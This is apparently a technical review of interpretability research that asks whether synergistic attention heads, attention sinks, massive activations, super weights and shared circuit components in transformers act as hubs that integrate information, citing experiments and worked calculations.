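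The experiments do show that the synergistic heads are important. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on a maths test more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant quarter lowered accuracy least. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads one after another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train half of a small model's heads at a time. Training the synergistic half improved maths accuracy most, but there was no such difference with ordinary supervised training.

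However, a quarter of all heads is a large share to call a core, and most of these heads are in the middle layers. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters apart from depth. A fall in maths accuracy also doesn't show that the model's specialised parts still worked but could no longer combine their results.

### Synergy between unrelated heads

The way these studies calculate synergy can also make unrelated heads look synergistic. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the amounts of information that two heads separately provide about an outcome, and $I_{12}$ is what they provide together, then

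$$\text{synergy}=I_{12}-I_1-I_2+\text{redundancy}.$$

Any overestimate of redundancy therefore raises synergy by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues set redundancy to the smaller of $I_1$ and $I_2$. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the earlier study, which Rosas also worked on, used the same rule. They note that the rule is standard for variables with a bell-curve distribution but may be inappropriate for others, where it gives an upper bound on redundancy.

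Suppose two heads are independent, but each one's current output size provides 0.1 bits of information about its own next size. Together they provide 0.2 bits about the pair's next state. The rule sets redundancy at 0.1 bits, so synergy is $0.2-0.1-0.1+0.1=0.1$ bits, although neither head affects the other. The full calculation also divides up the information in the next state, which increases the error. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the synergy that persists from one step to the next is 0.2 bits, which is all the information the two heads provide about their next state.

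If two heads are unrelated, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller of the amounts of information they provide about their own futures. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its activity is steady from token to token and unlike that of other heads. Removing such a head might do a lot of damage simply because no other head does the same thing. A graph with these synergy values as edge weights would have almost no modules. It could also easily have high global efficiency, which is at least as high as the average edge weight when every pair of heads has an edge.

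Real heads are not completely unrelated, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. To find out how much it explains, one could pair each head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt. This would keep each head's steadiness but remove any interaction between heads. If the middle layers still came out as synergistic and the synergy graph as efficient, neither result would be evidence that heads integrate information.

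## Are attention sinks hub tokens?

Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive a large share of a model's attention whatever their content. They are by far the biggest hubs in a language model's attention graph, but they carry hardly any information from one token to another, so they aren't a connective core. Some sinks in vision models hold information about the whole image and come closer to being a connective core.

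### Attention received

One can treat each head's attention matrix as a directed weighted graph of tokens, as *Geometry of Reason* (2026) does. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and each row sums to one. The attention a token receives is its column sum:

$$r_j=\sum_{i\ge j}A_{ij}.$$

When one token attends to another, information moves the opposite way, from the attended token to the attending one. A token with a high column sum is therefore a source of information for many others.

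Causal masking lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so early tokens receive more attention even when every token spreads its attention evenly. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens with uniform attention, the first token receives a total of about 7.5, against an average of 1. Token $k$ receives roughly $\ln(1000/k)$, so about 135 tokens receive more than twice the average. *H2O* (2023) found that attention received follows a power law in real models, and called the tokens that receive the most "heavy hitters". Causal masking alone would produce some of this inequality, but the distribution would be closer to an exponential, which has fewer extreme values.

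Real sinks receive far more attention than this null model predicts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of attention goes to the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. If every token in a 1,000-token text gave 80% of its attention to the first token, that token would receive a total attention weight of about 800, or 107 times its value under uniform attention.

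*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) corrects for position by dividing a token's column sum by the number of tokens that can see it. This removes most of the bias, but under uniform attention the first token in a 1,000-token sequence would still score 0.0075 and the last 0.001. Dividing instead by the column sum expected under uniform attention would give every token a score of 1 in that case.

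Some researchers instead rank tokens by following attention from one token to the next, much as Google's PageRank follows links between web pages. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) proposes such a score. In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so a random walk that follows attention backwards almost always ends up there and stays. Without an adjustment, the first token gets the whole score even if attention is uniform. The method makes more sense for image models, where attention runs in both directions.

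### Deleting the first token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run language models on endless text. A model normally stores data about every earlier token, so its memory use keeps growing. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits this growth, but when they kept 1,024 in Llama-2-13B, its perplexity on a book was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

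(The pattern itself was not new. Barbero and colleagues point out that researchers had described it in 2019 as "null attention" and "no-op".)

It is tempting to conclude that the first tokens carry something essential, but the arithmetic of attention offers another explanation. If $s$ is the sink, a head's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i=A_{is}v_s+(1-A_{is})\,\bar v_i,$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Suppose the sink gets 80% of the attention and its value vector is zero. The output is then $0.2\,\bar v_i$. Deleting the sink makes the remaining weights add up to one again, so the output becomes $\bar v_i$, five times as large. The same thing happens in many heads at once, and later layers receive inputs unlike anything they saw in training.

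Removal can therefore make a token look important even if it transmits nothing. *CAOTE* (2025), a method for deciding which tokens to drop from memory, scores each token by how much its removal changes the attention output. In this example the change is four times the size of the original output, so the sink would get a very high score. That score makes sense for saving memory, but it isn't evidence that information passes through the sink. The damage from removing the first tokens also varied a lot between models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

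### A way for a head to do nothing

The softmax function makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head can't give every token zero weight when none is relevant. It can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by attending mostly to a token with a very small value vector. The factor $1-A_{is}$ in the formula above scales the head's output separately for each receiving token.

Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that begins the text. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest and the marker's is the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

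The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment by Gu and colleagues. They gave each head in a small language model an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero. The sinks moved to the extra key, which was a sink in 73% of heads, while the first token was no longer a sink in any. The model's loss was practically the same (3.72, compared with 3.73). A key with a zero value can't transmit anything, so the model evidently needed a place to put its attention, not the first token's content. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, the sinks mostly went back to the first token.

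*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention need sinks for certain tasks that depend on a trigger. Turning a token into a sink involves unusually large activations. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), it also involves a reorganisation of the hidden states two or three layers before the sink forms.

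### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if tokens give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In small models they trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. Models trained on too little data had no sinks.

By the same measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on ordinary text, 91% have one on random tokens, and 0% have one on text that repeats a single token. The repeated tokens all have identical vectors, so the first one doesn't stand out.

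Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink at the second token and only 2% at the first. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. The sink therefore does not have to be the first token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that early tokens usually become sinks because almost every other token can attend to them.

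### Keeping tokens apart

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, so in a deep model with a long text, the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. Heads that mostly attend to a sink blend less.

To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. But this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model always trained with the marker may work badly without it. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker fixed in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

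Their training experiments avoid this problem. Small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences developed many, even though the total amount of training text was the same. This fits their account, because over-mixing should be worse in long texts. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the more tokens a head has to choose from, the more often none of them is relevant.

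Barbero and colleagues expected bigger models to have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold of 30% and found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families.

If sinks do limit mixing, their role is nearly the opposite of a core's, because they help to keep tokens separate.

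### Weighting edges by what they transmit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) does much the same, but measures the vector after the head has transformed it. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses a score called write mass, the attention a token receives multiplied by the squared length.

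Neither correction is necessarily enough to stop a sink from looking like a hub. Suppose the first of 1,000 tokens receives 80% of everyone's attention and has a value vector one tenth as long as the others. The table gives its score on four measures, taking the length of the other value vectors as 1:

| Measure | First token | Average of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention received | 800 | 0.2 |
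| Attention × value length | 80 | 0.2 |
| Attention × squared value length | 8 | 0.2 |
| Attention × length of the part that varies between texts | 0 | Up to 0.2 |

The last measure is the most relevant to test 4, which is whether a node carries varied content. To calculate it, one would subtract a token's average value vector over many texts from its value vector in each text, then measure the length of the difference. That length is zero for a first token that is always the same marker. As Gu and colleagues point out, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention adds nothing from other tokens to its vector. Its value vector in a given head is therefore identical in every text.

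The first token can still shift other tokens' representations in a fixed direction, and the size of that shift can be useful. But it can't receive information from the rest of the text, so it can't pass any on as a hub would. It also wouldn't pass test 2 by itself, since a single hub has no other hub to link to.

Some language models have attention sinks at full stops and line breaks as well as at the first token. These later sinks can attend to the text before them and might carry a summary of it, so it would be worth measuring how much their value vectors vary.

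### Models without sinks

If a sink only lets attention heads reduce their output, a model with another way to do that shouldn't need one. Xiao and colleagues tried two replacements in models with 160 million parameters. One adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which has the same effect as an extra token with a key and value of zero. This model still relied on its first few tokens. The other puts a learned sink token at the start of every training text. With only that token and the 1,023 most recent ones in memory, this model's perplexity was 18.01, compared with 18.49 for an ordinary model that kept one starting token.

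Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which removed the requirement that attention weights sum to one. In a model with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate after it. If $Y$ is the attention output and $X$ is the layer's input, the gated output is

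$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. These are results for a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On every number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
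| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On every number, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |

Removing the sink didn't harm the model, but it probably wasn't the main reason the model improved. The shared gate left almost two thirds of the attention on the first token in place, yet it reduced perplexity about 85% as much as the best gate did. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linearity that a gate adds. Model size can't explain the improvement, because one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

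The gate made more difference with long texts. In a smaller model, scores on a long-context test were nearly equal at 32,000 tokens (79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without). After the context was extended to 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 at that length with the gate and 31.7 without. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models which depend on sinks adapt poorly to this extension. A model without a sink may still attend unevenly to its context, since recent text also tends to attract attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) therefore treats sinks and uneven attention as separate problems.

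The success of gates is also evidence against a core. Each token's gate depends only on that token's own vector and moves no information between tokens. If a gate can replace a sink's function, that function probably didn't involve exchanging information between tokens.

### Sinks that store information

Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually have no causal mask, so any patch can gather information from all the others and send it back to them. A sink in such a model could therefore be a real hub.

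*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports possible hub tokens in DINOv2, a large image model. About 2% of the model's patch tokens, mostly in plain background areas, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. Simple classifiers trained on single tokens identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79% of the time from these long-vector tokens, compared with 17% from ordinary patch tokens. The long-vector tokens also contained less information about their own position. The model therefore seems to have reused uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

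(The definition of an outlier matters here. Darcet and colleagues chose their cutoff after seeing two distinct groups of tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead labels the longest 2% in every model, a rule that finds outliers even where the lengths hardly differ.)

Darcet and colleagues then added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input, and the long patch tokens disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, with a somewhat larger gain in labelling the parts of a scene. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) moved the outliers into an added token without retraining and got comparable performance, so it doesn't seem to matter much which token holds the outliers.

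Other tokens may not use a token that contains global information to get that information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the sinks' value vectors in trained vision models. They found two kinds of sink. Some had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero changed little, as expected if the sinks let attention heads do nothing. Others, which they call broadcast sinks, had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every patch. Setting these to zero substantially changed the final patch vectors.

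Broadcast sinks influence the whole network, as members of a core would, but they carry fairly little information about the particular image. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image, the patches changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary patch's value. Most of the signal was therefore the same for every image, at least in the heads they tested. The experiment measured only the final patch vectors, so it could have missed information that the model uses elsewhere, such as in the separate token that summarises the image.

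Transformers can learn a broadcast hub if the task requires one. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to pick one token and add a rotated copy of it to all the others. Nearly all the attention in the first layer went to the chosen token. Its value vector was as long as the other tokens' vectors and carried the content they needed.

In their vision models, gating unexpectedly reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Removing one kind of sink may therefore lead to more of a hub-like kind. The same effect is worth looking for in gated language models, although the first token could not be the hub there.

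Engineers can also build such hubs deliberately. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, gives each image its own registers and uses them to collect and exchange information across the set. A good test would be to swap one image's registers for those from an unrelated set. If the registers work as intended, the model should still process each image correctly but misjudge how the images fit together.

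## Are massive activations, outlier features and super weights hub units?

Massive activations are not hubs in Shanahan's sense, even though a language model can collapse without them. Their values are nearly the same for every text, so they carry almost no information about the text. Super weights help produce those values. Outlier features might be hubs, but the studies below haven't tested whether models use the variation in them.

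### Outlier features and massive activations

An outlier feature is a coordinate of the residual stream that takes large values at many tokens. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) describes a few such coordinates in six BERT-family models. Disabling them significantly disrupted the models, although it changed less than one in a million of their parameters. The effect varied in four other transformers.

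*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Outlier features make it harder to compress a model by rounding its numbers. If the largest value is 60, an 8-bit scale with 127 steps on each side of zero has a step size of about 0.47, so values with magnitude below about 0.24 become zero. *LLM.int8()* avoids this damage by processing outlier features at higher precision. In this example, the rounding destroys information in the other coordinates, so the damage doesn't show that the outlier itself carries information.

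A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for values that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive values were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text had at most four. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at words such as "and" and "of".

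Massive activations differ in size and position in other models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3's can exceed about 65,500, the largest value that a common 16-bit number format can hold. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B's occur at the first full stop, unless the text begins with the special start marker.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a coordinate with massive activations. This is partly because an outlier feature must, by definition, have large values in at least 6% of token positions, while massive activations at two tokens in their 4,096-token texts affect only 0.05%.

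### Super weights

A super weight is a single learned parameter whose removal ruins the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that deleting just one could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions, mostly with four options:

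| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights of the relevant kind and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the evidence is weak because they chose weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for weights that cause activation spikes. The largest weights may not cause them.

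In a graph of neurons and coordinates, a super weight is an edge, so it can't be a hub. It also adds little to the total strength of the neuron at its end, so a hub measure based on strength could easily miss the most important weight in the model. The super weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked in OLMo-1B were on average about 58 times as large as their neighbours. Each MLP neuron in that model has 2,048 outgoing weights. If these were all equal, making one of them 58 times as large would increase the neuron's total strength by less than 3%.

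### From an early MLP block to an attention sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations arise and lead to attention sinks. The process starts with the first token. It can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, which tends to move it towards a direction that triggers the next step. In each of seven models, over 98% of tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can develop them in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

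An early MLP block then amplifies the token. In most recent models, this block computes

$$y=W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}h\big),$$

where $h$ is the normalised input and SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged but reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. If one coordinate of $h$ has a large value $x$, both factors grow in proportion to $x$, so the output grows roughly with $x^2$.

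Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified such a coordinate in each of six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the input was 8.8 at the first token of an example text, and all the others were below 2. The output reached about 400. For a large enough input at this coordinate, nearly all the output comes from one MLP neuron, whose outgoing weights are concentrated on a few coordinates of the residual stream. Llama-3.2-1B is also one of the five models in which deleting the largest weights did nothing, so it may have super weights that a search by size missed. (Mixture-of-experts models have a few similarly critical experts, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.)

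Shangwen Sun and colleagues simplify the mathematics by treating SiLU as leaving its input almost unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found that this was approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23. This disagreement affects the formula for the amplifier but not the rest of the process.

The massive value then stays in the residual stream, because the middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel it by adding a value of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the 4th of the 64 attention and MLP blocks creates the massive activations and the 62nd removes them.

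Before each block reads the residual stream, LLaMA2-7B normalises the token's vector by dividing it by its root mean square. Suppose two of a token's 4,096 coordinates are 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest are about 0.3 in magnitude. Ignoring the learned scaling, normalisation turns the two large values into about 55 and −33, and the rest into about 0.006. Without the massive values, the rest would have been about 1, so the massive values make the other coordinates about 150 times smaller after normalisation.

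Normalisation also removes most of the variation in the massive values themselves. If both are 5% larger in another text, the normalised values are still 55 and −33. Each attention head computes the token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. Heads whose queries point towards that key attend to the token in almost any text, which makes the token an attention sink.

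### Breaking the chain

Mao and colleagues tested part of this chain by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token in ten sentences. Normally the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Its share fell to about 46% when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or below, and the massive activations disappeared at −25. Some of the remaining attention may come from causal masking, since the first token of a ten-token sentence would receive 29% even if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

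However, setting the coordinate to zero left the sink at about 89%. The sink doesn't seem to need a large positive value, although a strongly negative one can switch it off. The claim that this single coordinate controls the process is therefore a bit too strong, at least for sinks.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) intervened on the massive activations by overwriting three coordinates throughout the model. In Llama-3-8B, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, close to the 4.2% that uniform attention would give in texts of 128 tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the same intervention left the attention sinks intact.

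Overwriting the coordinates that carry massive activations raised the loss in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while overwriting random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their attention sinks, so losing the sink can't be the only reason that removing massive activations does damage. Li used only eight texts. He also overwrote the coordinates at every token, so some of the damage may have come from changing ordinary values.

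### Setting the value to zero or to its mean

These interventions show that massive activations are necessary, but not whether they carry content. Mingjie Sun and colleagues separated the two questions by setting the massive values first to zero and then to their averages over 100 texts. They did this once, at the layer where the values first appear:

| Model and intervention | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
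|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model needs the massive activations to be present, but they don't need to vary with the text. The largest in LLaMA2-7B did vary, with a standard deviation of 141 compared with about 0.5 for ordinary activations, so its variation could in principle have carried information. But the two massive activations both varied by about 5.5% of their means, which suggests that they rise and fall together, and normalisation removes changes they share.

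Normalisation also helps to explain why setting the massive activations to zero is so destructive. Without them, normalisation makes the first token's other coordinates about 150 times larger, so the collapse reflects this change as well as the loss of the massive activations.

This result also bears on whether the sinks at full stops and line breaks hold a summary of the earlier text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, once massive activations had appeared, the vectors of the different tokens that had them pointed in nearly the same direction. Any summary would have to be stored in the suppressed coordinates. That makes these tokens unlikely hubs, although a later layer could have weights large enough to read those coordinates.

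Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on register tokens in DINOv2, the vision model in which Darcet and colleagues found signs of hub-like tokens. They replaced each register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. The registers may still hold information about individual images, but these models don't need it to classify them. Other tasks, such as labelling the parts of a scene, might depend on it more.

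### Models with one and not the other

Changing the architecture can separate sinks from massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio is the share of heads that have a sink:

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
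| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention (a gate on every number) | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three versions with different normalisation have about as many sinks as the standard model, or more, but much smaller extreme values. Two of them still have values above 100, so they may not have eliminated massive activations. Training only on later positions cuts the sink ratio by more than two thirds but makes the largest activation ten times larger. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, but sinks can form without them, and having them doesn't guarantee many sinks.

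None of these changes raised perplexity. Similarly, when Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, the massive activations disappeared and the model performed just as well. A trained model can therefore depend completely on a few coordinates that a slightly different model would never have developed.

Chance also partly determines which coordinates become massive. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were different in every copy. In the copy they followed through training, these coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

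The training algorithm strongly affects their size. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. They also cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers after its developers replaced Adam with another optimiser. This supports the suspicion that hubs among individual coordinates can be by-products of the optimiser.

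Large values may arise because they help during training. Many later tokens attend to a sink token, so it accumulates training signals from all of them, and normalisation weakens these signals in proportion to the size of the token's vector. When McClendon and colleagues deleted the largest coordinate in a small model, the vector's overall size fell by only about 5%. Several large coordinates therefore seem to contribute to weakening the signals, which doesn't require them to exchange information.

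### Applying the four tests

Massive activations pass the first test only if it measures influence rather than the number of connections. In the LLaMA2-7B example, two of 4,096 coordinates account for more than 99.99% of the squared length of the token's vector. Their large values don't give them more connections than the other coordinates, because later layers can read every coordinate.

They don't pass the second test. The affected coordinates rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios, so a correlation graph would link them strongly. In Llama-3.2-1B, they rise together because one MLP neuron writes to all of them at once. There is no sign that they send anything to each other.

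The third test is harder to judge because none of these studies divides a model into modules and calculates participation. Massive activations can influence attention heads throughout the middle layers, so their effects probably reach many modules, but the first token receives no information from later tokens.

On the fourth test, the result of setting the values to their means is close to decisive for the two LLaMA2 models. If specialised parts of the model exchanged information through these values, fixing them should have caused errors on at least some of the tasks, but it did not. Massive activations supply something the whole model needs, like the fuel depot on the airline map, but they don't carry information between its parts.

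The same evidence doesn't exist for outlier features, which have large values at many tokens and so could carry more content. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines an extreme case in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. One coordinate is large at every position, and deleting it made the model repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt. The paper suggests that this coordinate is also more like a constant bias. Deleting the largest coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on a small set of maths problems, perhaps because several of its coordinates are about equally large.

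Replacing LLaDA's coordinate with its average value would show whether a constant is enough to maintain performance. If performance still fell, the next step would be to insert its values from a different text and measure which abilities declined.

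## Do different circuits run through the same components?

Circuits for different tasks often share attention heads and MLP blocks, but they mostly use different neurons inside those blocks. Much of the overlap may therefore come from counting a whole block as one node.

Each circuit accounts for a model's behaviour on only one task, so a connective core should appear in the circuits for many different tasks.

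### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers usually start with a pair of inputs that differ in one relevant detail. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". If the second "Tom" becomes "Anna", the answer should be "Tom". Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other. If the model's preference between the two names changes a lot, that component matters for this choice.

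Replacing a component's output doesn't show whether the component affects the answer directly or through other components. Path patching separates these effects by sending the replaced output along one connection and holding everything else at its original value. Researchers typically find the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

Large models have too many connections to test individually, so recent studies mostly estimate the effects. A common method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

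$$s_{i\to j}\approx\Delta h_i\cdot\overline{\nabla_{h_j}m},$$

where $\Delta h_i$ is the difference between $i$'s outputs on the two inputs, $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, and the bar averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. The program keeps the edges with the largest scores, perhaps the top 2.5%.

To check the circuit, researchers run the model on the original input but give every edge outside the circuit the signal it carries on the altered input. Suppose the preference for "Anna" is 3 on the original input, −3 on the altered input and 2.1 with only the circuit intact. The circuit then restores 5.1 points of the 6-point difference, a faithfulness of 85%.

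Comparing two inputs helps with test 4, the test of whether a component carries varied content. A component with the same output on both inputs scores zero, even if the model would collapse without it. Being in a circuit is therefore better evidence that a component carries information than the model collapsing when that component is deleted.

### Two tasks with 25 heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One was the name task above. In the other, the model was given a description of three coloured objects and had to give the colour of one of them.

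In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy the answer from the prompt. Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the names circuit, while a different group steers them towards the right object in the colours circuit. Together, the two circuits use 32 heads, 25 of which are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

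GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervention gave the model the answer by elimination. Forcing the fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which doesn't require the heads to interact. The better evidence comes from forcing the inhibition heads alone. This raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected if the heads interact as they do in the name circuit.

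The researchers chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the 78% overlap isn't typical. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year had 18 components, of which only four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. In GPT2-XL, none of the ten most important heads for names were among the ten most important for colours, although many did the same kind of job. Larger models may be able to carry out the same steps with different heads.

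### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two circuits each contain 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, picked at random. Each head in the first circuit has a 20 in 144 chance of being in the second, so they share

$$20\times\frac{20}{144}\approx2.8$$

heads on average. They would share seven or more less than 1% of the time.

Most studies report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For two random sets of $K$ components out of $N$, the index is roughly $K/(2N-K)$, which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses as its baseline. Here that baseline is 0.07.

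This baseline is too low if both circuits are concentrated in the same layers. If all 20 heads in each circuit came from the last six layers, which have 72 heads, the circuits would share an average of 5.6 heads by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore also uses a null model that shuffles heads only within their own layers.

The realistic maximum for the Jaccard index is also well below 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, keeping the top 5% of edges. The average index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what differed between the versions.

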